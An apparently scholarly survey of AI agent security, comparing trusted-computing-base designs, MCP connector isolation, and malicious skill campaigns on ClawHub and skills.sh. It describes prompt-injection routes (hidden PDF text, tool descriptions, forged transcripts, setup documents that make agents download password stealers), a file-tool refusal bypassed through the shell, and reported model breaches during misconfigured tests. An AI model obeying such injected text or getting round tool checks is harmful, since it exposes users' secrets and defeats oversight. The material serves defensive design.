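NanoBot did best in the third row, where the attacks included an attempt to rewrite the agent's own code, but probably not because of its small core. As the project's documentation recommends, Pirch and colleagues switched on NanoBot's sandbox, which works only on Linux and is off by default. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed all five of these tests. The researchers did not test NanoBot with its sandbox off, so the effect of the small core is unmeasured. Users who keep the default settings cannot assume they will get the result in the table.

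The attacks that succeeded against NanoBot fit the argument about privilege. A script in one skill overwrote the agent's memory file, and another skill read a secret that a different skill had saved. The skills were outside the core, but nothing separated them from each other or from the agent's memory. All four agents also revealed one user's secret to another user and sent an unsolicited message to a third party.

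### Model output with the user's full authority

Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, whose privileges they considered more tightly controlled. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three of these, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found similar weaknesses. The agents run under an ordinary account, but the title compares them to code in ring 0, a processor's most privileged mode, because whatever the model outputs takes effect with all the user's permissions, whether the user, a web page or a downloaded skill prompted it. A sandbox around the agent limits all three sources together, but does not give the web page less authority than the user.

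One of their experiments is particularly relevant to a design like NanoBot's. When the file tool refused to write to a forbidden location, the same write succeeded through the shell. The check belonged to one tool and not to the whole process, so mediation was incomplete. If tools 1 to n can cause the sets of effects A₁ to Aₙ, a model that can call all of them has the authority

> A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ.

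An agent with twenty carefully restricted tools and one unrestricted shell has the authority of the shell. Splitting a core into many tools, each with its own checks, also creates more places where a check can be missing.

Saved sessions were also vulnerable. When Li and colleagues added a forged record to the transcript of an earlier session, all three agents loaded it on resuming as if the user had written it. A skill that still runs under the user's account could do the same if it can reach the transcript, without needing to trick the model with hidden instructions.

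They also compared agents with a checklist of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 have an equivalent that works in essentially the same way. Another 26 exist in a weaker form, which depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path bypasses, and 65 are missing. The totals count a missing debugger as much as a missing privilege boundary, so they do not measure danger. The researchers based 84 of the 116 verdicts only on their analysis of documentation and design. Thirteen experiments on 25 mechanisms matched the analysis for 16, refined it for 7 and changed the verdict for 2, so the analysis seems fairly reliable. The experiments used a single model in non-interactive mode and did not measure how often attacks succeed.

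### The case for counting the model

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that in many agents the model has become a central part of the TCB, and an unusually poor one. The same input can produce different outputs. Nobody can prove that a model will always apply a policy correctly, and attackers can search systematically for harmless-looking text that makes it fail. If a model refuses improper requests 99% of the time, the attacker works on the remaining 1%. With independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

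> 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, which may help the attacker, since wording that works once may well work again.

Pirch and colleagues instead treat the model as completely untrusted, like a user whom a stranger might deceive. That is a sensible design aim, but the model is outside the TCB only if the property holds whatever the model outputs. Their experiments show that whether it does varies between agents.

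The researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. With the original model, Qwen3.5, all 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. With GPT-5.5 only five did, although OpenClaw's software was the same. For the other eleven, the model evidently made the difference, so it was inside OpenClaw's TCB for the properties those attacks threatened. The researchers did not adapt the attacks on OpenClaw to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker could probably make more than five succeed. In IronClaw, the attacks on the agent's code, system prompt, environment variables and stored credentials failed with all four models. One would expect this if the model were outside the TCB for those properties, but tests with four models do not come close to covering every possible output.

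### Three designs that keep the model out

Trinity, PunkGo and AgentKernel each put deterministic software between the model and something worth protecting.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes Trinity, an architecture in which the model can only suggest actions from a fixed list, such as sending an email with a given recipient and text. A policy program allows or denies each action, and an adapter carries out those it allows. Documents and tool results carry labels such as "untrusted" or "confidential". If hidden text in a PDF leads the model to suggest emailing the user's private key to an attacker, the program refuses because the key is confidential. Bhattarai and Vu offer a theorem that no model output can cause a denied action, provided that the program is correct and every action passes through it. As with any reference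 monitor, the guarantee depends mostly on these conditions. They set targets for an evaluation, including no policy violations and fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, but report no results.

PunkGo, the kernel described in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), protects the record of what agents did. Every log entry contributes to a single hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters an entry. When Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, it no longer matched the original hash. The model is therefore outside the TCB for the integrity of the record, though someone with administrator rights could rebuild the whole log. But the kernel does not carry out or confine actions. An agent acts first and then reports, so a manipulated model could delete a file and report something else, or report nothing. For the safety of the user's files, the model is still in the TCB unless something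 else confines the agent.

AgentKernel (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest scope. It routes all access to models, tools and storage through three adapters. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel lists the files and network addresses the tool may use, and eBPF programs in Linux restrict the tool and all its child processes to that list. Zou and colleagues state explicitly that they do not claim their TCB is small.

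| Design | Trusted in place of the model | What should hold whatever the model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Action parser, policy engine, labeller and flow checker, tool adapters, audit log | No denied action or forbidden transfer of data takes place through the tools it controls |
| PunkGo | Kernel (event log, budget ledger, permission checker, format checker, proof generator), hardware, the hash function SHA-256 | Agents cannot alter the committed record unnoticed |
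| AgentKernel | Central registry of agent identities, local kernel, three adapters, Linux's eBPF subsystem, cryptographic functions | No tool exceeds the permissions that its developer and operator have both granted |

The people who write the policies belong on each list as well. AgentKernel's list also includes the eBPF subsystem, whose verifier and helpers have a long history of security bugs.

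The labeller may be the hardest of these parts to get right. If a model reads a confidential email and an untrusted web page and then writes a paragraph, the safe rule is to label the paragraph both confidential and untrusted, because ordinary software cannot tell which source the paragraph draws on. Zou and colleagues point out that under this rule, one web page can make most of a session's memory unusable. AgentKernel instead labels each memory according to the passages that appear to support it. Zou and colleagues concede that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between passages, so that a memory receives too lenient a label. Bhattarai and Vu prefer an explicit, logged step that removes a label, which means trusting whoever authorises it.

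### Policies that depend on meaning

These designs work best when a policy depends on something a program can look up, such as a recipient's address. The property left open in the calendar example, that the agent pays only genuine bills, is harder to enforce because a false bill can look exactly like a real one.

Some policies seem to require judgement only because the checker is in the wrong place. A rule about mouse clicks would be meaningless for an agent that operates a web browser, since a click at a given point on the screen could do anything. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites. An ordinary program can recognise a request to post a comment on a particular page, and allow or deny it.

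No interface makes bills that simple to check. An ordinary program can check that the payee is on a list of suppliers, that the bill quotes an open order, and that the amount does not exceed the order. The model is then outside the TCB for this rule, if it cannot change the list or the orders. But the rule is a substitute for the policy. It blocks a genuine bill from a new plumber and allows payment to a listed supplier for goods that never arrived. To enforce the policy itself, someone or something has to judge whether the bill is genuine.

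That could be a person, as when PunkGo holds risky actions for approval. The person then joins the TCB and needs evidence that does not come from the model or the bill. It could also be a second model, which AgentKernel uses to judge whether an action fits the user's goal when its fixed rules are not enough. But if an attacker controlled that model's answers, false bills would pass, so the second model is in the TCB for this policy. It is also not a fully independent check, because Li and colleagues found that a model acting as a permission monitor received text that the agent controlled, so the same deceptive wording might mislead both models.

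A policy that a program can enforce may still need a model to write it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should have access only to that issue and its comment box, but nobody knows this until the user makes the request. A model could translate the request into permissions before the agent reads any outside text. Strangers could not then influence the translation, although the model could still misunderstand the user. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent has already read text that strangers may have written. Clearing the agent's memory before working out the new permissions is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

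So it seems that a policy about meaning cannot be enforced in full without trusting a model or a person to judge it. What a designer can do is limit the damage from a wrong judgement. AgentKernel combines permissions by intersection:

> S_effective = S_developer ∩ S_operator ∩ S_context

If a model influences only the last set, an attacker who deceives it can at worst stop it from removing a permission. The result still lies within S_developer ∩ S_operator, which ordinary software can enforce. For the bills, fixed rules would set the list of suppliers and the maximum amounts, and a model could only veto payments that the rules allow. A deceived model might let through a false bill from a listed supplier, but not a payment to anyone else. However, the model is now in the TCB for availability, because it can also veto a genuine bill.

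## Connectors for the Model Context Protocol: isolating a new tool

In the NanoBot tests, a sandbox around the whole agent protected the agent's code, but one skill could still read another's secret. The calendar example used a narrower boundary, with the connector in its own process and a token for a single host. Many agents attach connectors through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between an AI application and outside tools. A connector that follows the standard normally runs in its own process or on another machine, but a separate process protects the agent only if it has fewer rights than the agent, which MCP does not ensure.

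### Hosts, clients and servers

In MCP, the host is the application that the user runs, such as a desktop assistant or a coding agent. A connector is called a server, even if it is a small program on the user's laptop. For each server, the host creates a client that exchanges messages only with that server. A request that uses a calendar server goes through these steps.

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of arguments.
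2. The host adds the descriptions to the model's input, which enlarges the action surface.
3. The model asks to create an event. The host decides whether to allow this, and the client passes the request to the server.
4. The server contacts the calendar company and returns the result, which the host adds to the model's input.

The model reads the tool description, so a hostile developer can put instructions in it, such as to first fetch a file with a different server's tool.

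According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to "see into" other servers. This separation applies to the messages MCP carries. It doesn't stop a local server running under the host's account from opening the file where the host saves the conversation.

The host starts a local server as a subprocess and communicates with it through its standard input and output, a transport called stdio. Unless someone restricts the server, it can read the user's files and contact any address. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can execute any code because the host has started it, and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

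A remote server runs on its operator's machine, so it cannot open local files, though it still receives any appointments it handles. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator can also change the tool descriptions at any moment, whereas a local server changes only when the user installs an update. MCP also does not inherently give a server the identity of the user who made a request, so a server with broad privileges may act for the wrong person.

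### What the specification leaves to the host

One of MCP's design principles is that servers should be extremely easy to build. The host therefore takes on the complicated work, including most of the decisions that security depends on. In the current (July 2026) revision of the specification, the host decides which servers to connect to, which parts of the conversation each may see, whether the user has consented, and how results from one server reach another. The code that makes these decisions is part of the trusted core.

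The host also has to decide whether to trust a server's description of its tools. A server can attach hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data or never contacts the outside world. Without hints, the host should assume that the tool may change or destroy things. But a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, and the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) advises anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox. It adds that, in practice, most clients trust a server simply because it is installed.

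The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a host that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command it will run, warn that this is dangerous, and wait for approval. It only recommends that the host run the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges. A host can therefore meet the requirements and still give a new server all the user's rights, with approval from a user who has seen the program's name but not what it does.

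### HCP's trusted parts and invariants

A sandbox can confine a server to one calendar, but it cannot check whether the user authorised this caller to delete this event. That check has to happen where a request becomes an action. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes HCP, a reference runtime for such checks named after the Handle Capability Protocol.

HCP bases its decisions on grants. A grant states which caller may perform which operation on which resource, and until when. For a caller p, operation c, resource r and time t, the rule is:

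> run(p, c, r, t) ⇒ grant(p, c, r, t) ∧ (needs_approval(c) ⇒ approved)

Approval is required in addition to a grant and cannot replace one. Suppose a user is allowed to read a calendar note, and hidden text in the note causes the model to try to send a secret to a stranger. Even if the user clicks "yes" without thinking, HCP blocks the message because no grant covers the stranger's address. A grant can also let someone read a colleague's note, which a simple ownership check would wrongly block.

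HCP can store data in a vault and give the caller a handle, an identifier for that data. The vault checks that the caller owns the handle and that it hasn't expired, whereas a capability token is enough by itself. These checks are sensible because MCP passes such identifiers as ordinary tool arguments, so they may well end up in a transcript.

The following parts have to work correctly, in addition to the language runtime and operating system below them:

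- the host, the configuration that identifies callers, and the channel through which a person approves actions;
- HCP's policy engine, grant store, data vault, task machinery and audit log;
- every adapter, the code that connects HCP to a particular tool.

Liu numbers eight invariants and pairs each with tests that should fail if the invariant does.

| | Invariant | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | A tool's description gives it no authority | Change only the wording and confirm that the decision stays the same |
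| I2 | Approval counts only with a matching grant | Approve a write that has no grant; attempt a granted write without approval |
| I3 | HCP checks the resource that the adapter will really use | Have the caller name a different resource from the real one |
| I4 | Rights belong to a particular caller | Try the wrong caller, a legitimate delegate, and another caller's handle or approval |
| I5 | A grant covers only its stated scope, operation, resource and period | Vary each one separately; revoke the grant |
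| I6 | Explicit transfers respect the data's owner, lifetime and label | Use an expired handle; send personal data to a target that does not accept it |
| I7 | Each refusal leaves its own record | Remove the log; offer the record of an earlier call instead |
| I8 | Protocol details and approvals must be valid for the present request | Omit required details; make the headers contradict the message; reuse an approval |

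HCP limits each approval to one use by issuing a string tied to the caller, the exact request and an expiry time. It marks the string as used before the action starts and checks the grant again, so a revocation in the meantime still takes effect. This does not prove that anyone read the request before approving it.

### Eighteen attacks and sixteen removed checks

Liu's main benchmark has 18 attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. A script issues each harmful request, so the benchmark measures what happens once a request arrives, not how often a model would make one. Scores depend on actual effects, such as an entry in a ledger of writes. If the setup for an attack fails, the trial counts as inconclusive rather than as a successful defence.

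| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on execution | 18 | 25 |
| Description scanning, ownership checks and prompts, with every prompt approved | 11 | 24 |
| The same, with high-risk prompts declined | 3 | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Separate gateway and access control list (ACL) | 0 | 25 |

The second and third rows are evidence against relying on prompts. Declining the prompts stopped most of the remaining attacks, but it also stopped 10 of the 24 legitimate tasks that had previously worked.

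HCP's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Liu developed HCP and built the attacks around the properties it enforces. The ACL version in the last row is more informative, because it shares no policy or runtime code with HCP but enforces the same eight invariants and did equally well. This suggests that the protection comes from the checks and does not require HCP's centralised design.

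Liu also removed 16 mechanisms from HCP, one at a time, and reran the whole benchmark each time. Without grant matching, six more attacks succeeded. Seven of the removals let no additional attack through, but six of those seven changed the result of a separate test aimed at the missing check. For example, when HCP believed the caller about which resource was involved, it allowed an unauthorised read that none of the 18 attacks had attempted. The seventh removal was the audit log, which records attacks but doesn't block them, and removing it took away records that the benchmark scores separately. Removing the approval check, one of the six, made three trials inconclusive and reduced the number of completed legitimate tasks from 25 to 24. The other five removals changed neither the attack results nor the number of completed tasks, so a developer who looked only at those figures could have deleted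 any of the five checks without noticing a problem.

In another experiment, two models worked on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated email, travel, banking and messaging environments. With no checks, deepseek-v4-pro carried out four of the attacker's goals. It made seven attacker-directed calls under the ACL version and three under HCP, and all ten were blocked. The other model, gpt-6.1-sol, never attempted an attack, and neither did three more models in a follow-up, so the evidence that the checks stop a manipulated model comes from ten calls by one model.

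The checks also interfered with ordinary work. In the follow-up, without any attack, the models completed 68 of 69 scored tasks when unrestricted, 60 of 68 under the ACL and 59 of 67 under HCP. Each task's grants came from a reference solution, so the policy was more precise than most users could write.

### The adapter inside HCP's process

When HCP calls an adapter, it passes the adapter an object that belongs to the runtime. Liu acknowledges that a malicious adapter in the same process could use this object to call internal functions or alter shared state, and that HCP does not sandbox the adapter. Hostile adapters are therefore outside the threat model.

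Suppose a calendar adapter declares that it only needs to read events. HCP uses this declaration to decide which callers may use the adapter, but the declaration does not restrict the adapter's own code. An attacker who rewrote the adapter could add a grant, read another user's data from the vault and delete the log entry. The adapter is therefore in the TCB for all eight invariants, whatever scope it declares. Each new adapter adds all its code and libraries to the TCB, as did the calendar connector that ran in the core's process.

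This is a clear case of silent expansion. None of the 18 attacks involves a hostile adapter, so HCP could score 0 out of 18 both before and after fifty adapters were installed, even though the trusted code had grown many times over.

Running the adapter in a separate process, without the runtime object, would solve only part of the problem, because HCP also relies on the adapter to report which resource it will use. A malicious adapter could report the team calendar, for which the caller has a grant, and then open the private one. The ACL version likewise depends on the service that identifies the resource. Removing this dependence requires limiting the process's access to the team calendar, so that the process boundary enforces the grant even if the adapter misreports the resource.

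### Six isolation boundaries

Developers can choose between several boundaries for a local server. All of them leave the hardware, the host's operating-system kernel and the core in the TCB.

| Boundary | What the server still shares | What joins the TCB | What a flaw exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process | The core's memory, open files and permissions | The server and its libraries | Everything the core can reach |
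| Separate process, same account | The kernel and the user's files | The core's message-handling code, plus the server and its libraries for any property that depends on those files | The user's files, and any keys the process inherited |
| Container | The kernel | The container software and its settings | The host, if the kernel has a flaw; any shared folder, if the settings are wrong |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, through a narrower interface | gVisor and its settings | gVisor's own restricted process; the host, if the kernel also has a flaw |
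| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | The hypervisor, the software that imitates devices, and their settings | The virtual machine, if its own kernel has a flaw; the host, if the hypervisor has one |
| WebAssembly component | The process of the WebAssembly runtime | The compiler, the runtime and the functions they offer the component | The memory of that process |

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network. The program's system calls still go directly to the host's kernel, so the kernel must withstand a program that may be hostile. Containers nevertheless prevent many ordinary attacks. Trend Micro's *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure* describes a request for the system's password file made through Playwright MCP, a server that controls a web browser. Because the server ran in a container, the request did not reach the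 host's files. If the server had run as an ordinary process with network access enabled, it could have exposed local files to anyone able to contact it.

gVisor handles most of a program's system calls itself, in a process with few privileges of its own, and makes a smaller set of calls to the host. An attacker therefore usually needs one flaw in gVisor and another in the kernel. A small virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own, which can stay outside the TCB for the host's files, because a server that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. The price is the memory and start-up time of another kernel.

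WebAssembly, like software fault isolation, keeps a program's memory accesses within a region. A component starts with no access to files or the network and can call only the functions it is given. This makes its authority easy to inspect, but giving it a function that opens any file on request would undo the benefit. Many existing servers need changes before they can run this way because they rely on an ordinary operating system.

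Running a server as a separate process seems fast enough for most agents. In Liu's overhead study, the MCP server took 0.68 seconds to start, and the median time to copy a file, with one read and one write, was then 2.28 milliseconds. HCP's checks added about 0.3 milliseconds and the ACL's at most 0.1. Operations on HCP's in-memory test data had medians below 0.1 milliseconds, but they did less work, so the process boundary does not account for all of the difference. For comparison, gpt-6.1-sol took 4.6 seconds to answer a typical request. Memory was a bigger problem for HCP, which kept every task and log entry and grew by 7.7 megabytes over 1,000 workflows. An agent that runs for months would need a way to move those records elsewhere.

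For a server from an unknown developer, gVisor or a small virtual machine is probably worth the extra trouble. A container may be enough for a server that the user's own organisation has reviewed. Either way, each server needs its own boundary, because a single container around the whole agent does not separate the agent's parts from each other, as Pirch and colleagues showed in their attacks on NemoClaw.

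### Credentials and outgoing traffic

Even a perfect boundary around memory and files does not stop a server from misusing data it legitimately receives. The calendar server needs to read appointments and contact the calendar company. A rule that allows traffic only to that company's host would still let the server copy a confidential appointment into an event and invite an attacker who has an account with the same company.

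Liu observed the same limitation with real MCP servers. The table shows the results under three kinds of control. All three also stopped writes to files that had no grant.

| Control | Secret sent to an authorised destination | Unrelated note sent after reading a secret | Secret the caller already knew | Secret with a missing or wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants checked for each call | Leaked | Sent | Leaked | Leaked |
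| Limits on sending for the rest of the session | Blocked | Refused | Blocked | Leaked |
| Handles in place of the secret's text | Blocked | Sent | Leaked | Leaked |

Handles seem the best compromise, because the caller never sees the secret and unrelated work can continue. However, the strictest version refuses to show the text even when the user legitimately wants to see it. The session limits and the handles both depend on correct labels, so whoever labels the data is in the TCB when either is used.

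Credentials need similar treatment. If the server holds the password or access token for the user's calendar account, a flaw in the server exposes the whole account, however well the sandbox protects the laptop. Some tokens give access to much more than one calendar. The Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting others when an operation needs them. But if the server does not specify which permissions are necessary, the client requests every permission the server lists. The server's developer can therefore determine how much access the agent requests, and the user has to notice if it is too much. The guidance also forbids a server to accept a token issued for a different service, which limits where a stolen token works.

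A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the account's token so that the server never receives it. The server sends its request without the token, and the proxy checks the destination and the action, adds the token and forwards the request. CapSeal, a design that Liu discusses, uses a trusted broker in this way. The server can still misuse the account through requests that the proxy allows, but it cannot copy the token and use it elsewhere.

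The proxy then becomes part of the TCB, along with its rules and the person who writes them. It has to decrypt encrypted requests to inspect them, so it is also part of the TCB for the confidentiality of the appointments. An attacker may be able to get past the rules with a domain name that points to a harmless address when the proxy checks it and to a machine on the internal network a moment later, when the proxy connects. To prevent this, the proxy has to connect to the address it checked.

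Filtering only the server's traffic is not enough, because a malicious server can make the client send requests on its behalf. When a client connects to a remote server that requires a login, the server sends it a link to the login details. If the client runs in a cloud data centre and follows the link without checking it, the link may lead to an internal service that hands out the machine's own credentials. A server can also supply a login address containing commands, which run on the user's computer if the client opens the address through a command shell. Both attacks work without the server leaving its sandbox, so the client has to treat every address from a server as hostile input, and its outgoing traffic needs a filter too.

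Several servers can be dangerous together even if each has suitable limits. The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three may follow instructions hidden in the content and send the data to an attacker. Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. A new server can supply the missing element even if the installed servers stay the same, so the host has to recheck the whole set each time it adds one.

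All these controls depend on correct configuration. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that the breaches had occurred during misconfigured evaluations. A simple precaution is to test the boundary from inside by trying to reach places that the rules should block. Liu ran 151 such tests during the experiments with real servers, and every attempt to connect to the outside failed. The tests are easy enough to repeat whenever someone adds a server or changes a rule, but they can only find openings that somebody thought to try.

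## ClawHub and skills.sh: public registries of agent skills

A sandbox limits the damage that a connector or skill can do, but somebody still has to decide which ones to install. Many users find skills in public registries, which work like app stores. ClawHub hosts skills for the agent OpenClaw. The cloud company Vercel runs skills.sh. In 2026 attackers used both registries to spread programs that steal passwords and keys.

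A good registry can stop the TCB from changing without anyone's knowledge. But a skill that runs with the user's rights stays in the TCB, even if the registry records its publisher and exact bytes.

### From publication to use

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts and other documents. A skill typically reaches an agent as follows.

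1. The publisher uploads the folder or registers the code repository that contains it.
2. The registry lists the skill under a name, often with a count of installs.
3. The user, or the agent on the user's behalf, copies the folder to the user's machine.
4. When a task seems to match the skill, the agent adds the main file to the model's input. It opens the other documents only when it needs them.
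5. The agent follows the instructions, which may involve running a script, installing another program or fetching a web page.
6. The publisher changes the skill, and an update brings the new version to the machine.

A review at the second step covers only what the folder contains at that point, and new content can still arrive at the fifth and sixth steps. The review also has to cover the text, because a skill without scripts can still contain instructions for the agent to run a command. A malicious skill inherits the agent's authority, so according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, installing one gives its publisher control of the agent's identity, including any accounts the agent is logged in to.

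### ClawHub in early 2026

OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious software packages, dates a first group of harmful ClawHub skills to 27–29 January 2026 and a much larger group to the days up to 2 February. The security firm Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding.

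Of these skills, 335 seemed to come from one campaign. They were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools and automatic updaters, and their documentation included an instruction to first install another program, which stole passwords and other secrets. That program was not stored on ClawHub, so a reviewer who examined only the files there would have seen the instruction but not the program. The other six worked differently. Two, for example, contained working code for searching a prediction market, with a hidden command that ran during an ordinary search.

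By 16 February ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had risen to 824, just under 8%. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's estimate of about 17% for the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first few weeks. The samples differ, and these firms sell security products, so the true share is uncertain. Even the lowest of these figures is far too high to justify installing skills unchecked.

Checking every new skill by hand soon became unrealistic. According to Snyk, another security firm, daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February. Removing a harmful skill did not end the problem either. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one that disappeared from ClawHub on 3 February, while a similarly named variant was still available and had nearly 100 installs.

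### skills.sh in the summer of 2026

The attack on skills.sh began with harmless skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how someone copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills, to an account with a similar name.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | State of the skill files |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 July | The attacker copied the project, and its skills began to gain installs on skills.sh | Identical to the genuine ones |
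| 6 July | The attacker added harmful code elsewhere in the copied repository | Still clean |
| 11 July | The attacker put a harmful setup document in seven places, and the skills directed agents to it | Harmful |
| 1–2 August | Zenity Labs noticed the skills and reported them; Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours | Gone from the registry |

The setup document contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program that collected passwords, keys and access tokens. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and the agent opened the setup document only when it had to install or start Paperclip.

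By the time of the removal, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. Someone who installed six of the skills added six to this total, which also includes installs made before 11 July, while the files were still clean. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attack harmed.

The install counts nevertheless helped the attacker. On the day the skills became harmful, the leading one was eighth on the registry's list of trending skills. The registry tied install counts to a skill's name, so they carried over to new files that earlier users had never installed.

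The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Others identified the first as malicious in under two hours and the second within one hour, whereas the skills remained available for three weeks after they became harmful. PyPI is much older and many automated tools monitor it, which probably explains part of the difference.

### The bytes reviewed and the content used

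On skills.sh, a second review after 11 July could have found the harmful document, because it was in the repository. No second review of the folder would help if the folder stays the same and the skill tells the agent to read a web page whose owner later changes it. If b stands for the reviewed bytes and r(t) for whatever the skill fetches at time t, then

> content used at time t = b + r(t).

In June 2026 the firm AIR demonstrated this difference between what a reviewer checks and what an agent later uses. AIR claims the demonstration involved 26,000 agents.

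Comparing hashes can show that b has not changed since the review, but it gives no information about r(t). If the page is a fixed set of instructions, the publisher can include it in the folder, or record its hash so that the agent rejects a changed copy. Neither method works for a page that has to change, such as a weather forecast, so the agent has to treat that page as untrusted input. If the skill runs with the user's full rights and the agent follows any instructions on the page, the owner of the page is in the TCB.

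### What each field of a registry entry does

The table lists seven fields that a registry could keep for every skill. Each prevents one way the TCB could grow or change unnoticed, but each also depends on something that has to work correctly.

| Field | Route it closes | What the user has to trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | An update from somebody other than the original publisher | The publisher, the publisher's signing key, and whoever links that key to a name | A new publisher with a similar name |
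| Content hash | A change to the files after review | The program that compares hashes, and the source of the expected hash | Content from outside the files |
| Fixed version | An automatic update | Whoever decides when to change versions | A version that was harmful from the start; flaws that only an update would repair |
| Declared permissions | A default that gives every skill the user's full rights | The sandbox that enforces the declaration, and the person who accepts it | Misuse of a permission that the skill needs |
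| Dependencies | A library that arrives or changes unnoticed | The publishers of the libraries, and the tools that fetch and build them | Programs that the instructions tell the agent to install |
| Expiry | An approval that outlasts the reasons for it | The machine's clock, and whoever renews approvals | Harm before the expiry date; renewal without a review |
| Revocation | Continued use of a skill that somebody has found to be harmful | Whoever maintains the list of withdrawn skills, and the connection that delivers it | Harm before the discovery; a renamed copy |

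The content hash has to cover the whole folder, because a hash of SKILL.md alone could have stayed the same on skills.sh while the setup document changed. A registry can compute the hash from a sorted list of file names and the hash of each file, so that adding, removing or changing any file changes the result.

Pinning the version would have protected people who installed the Paperclip skills before 11 July, but anyone who installed them later would have pinned the harmful version. Waiting a week before accepting a new version, in case someone else found a problem, would not have been enough either, because this problem took three weeks to discover.

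As with HCP's adapters, a skill's declared permissions restrict nothing unless something outside the skill enforces them. One of the sandboxes available for connectors could do this, and the host could keep its own register of permitted destinations that the skill cannot edit.

The value of revocation depends on how quickly somebody discovers the harm. If an agent checks the list of withdrawn skills at intervals of Δ, the longest time for which it could keep using a harmful version is

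> time to discovery + time to withdrawal + Δ.

On skills.sh the first term was about 21 days and the second at most half a day, so checking hourly instead of daily would have made little difference. But if the agent never checks, nothing limits the last term. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that withdrawing the skills from the registry left installed copies in place, so users had to remove them themselves. An agent that does check also needs a rule for when the list is unavailable. If it refuses to load any skill, the registry operator is in the TCB for availability. If it continues to load skills, an attacker who can block the connection can keep a withdrawn skill in use.

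If the registry signs every skill with one key, anyone who steals that key can replace any skill. Giving each publisher a separate key limits the damage from a stolen key to that publisher's skills. However, users then need to know which key belongs to which publisher, and most would probably rely on the registry for this. The registry's operator could give a new user the wrong key, so the operator remains in the TCB unless the user gets the key from somewhere else.

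### What a valid signature proves

To sign a skill, the publisher combines its bytes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the result. If the signature scheme is sound,

> the signature on b is valid ⇒ somebody with the private key signed b.

This statement does not describe the skill's behaviour. An attacker can create a key, sign a harmless version on 5 July and a harmful one on 11 July, and both signatures will be valid. A signature would have stopped a third party from altering the skills in transit, but on skills.sh the owner of the listed account made the changes.

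An accurate record of origin can still mislead users. The attacker published one of the PyPI packages through an automated process that linked it to a public code repository. Zenity Labs found that the process had published a file the attacker had uploaded by hand. The visible source code was a decoy, so a user who traced the package to its repository and read the code would have reviewed the wrong program.

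Signatures are still useful because they let a registry withdraw everything signed with one key and let a user require that updates come from the same publisher. Deciding whether a skill is safe requires other evidence.

### Verification levels for individual skills

One proposal makes that evidence a separate field. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, treats every skill as untrusted code, even if its signature is valid, until somebody has verified its behaviour. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the reference implementation. A skill consists of a manifest M, its content and a signature σ over both:

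> Skill = (M, content, σ)

The manifest contains a secrecy label, a list of capabilities, the signer, a version number that can only increase, and one of four verification levels. A capability here is a declared kind of action, such as contacting a particular host, not a token. Before the agent reads any outside input, the runtime takes the following steps and rejects the skill if any of them fails.

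1. It checks that the manifest is complete and has no unknown fields.
2. It looks up the signer in a locked list of trusted keys and checks the signature.
3. It checks that the signer may approve skills with this secrecy label and that the operator may use them.
4. It checks that the signer has the authority to grant the stated verification level.
5. It registers the declared capabilities with a gate that examines the agent's tool calls.

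The level determines when the gate asks a person for approval. For an unverified skill, it asks before every action that the runtime cannot undo, such as sending an email. At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within its list of capabilities, so the gate approves the listed actions automatically. The "tested" level also requires the skill to pass a test. The "formal" level requires a machine-checked proof and is only an aspiration so far. Nobody can raise the level during a session, and a modified skill must be verified again before the next session.

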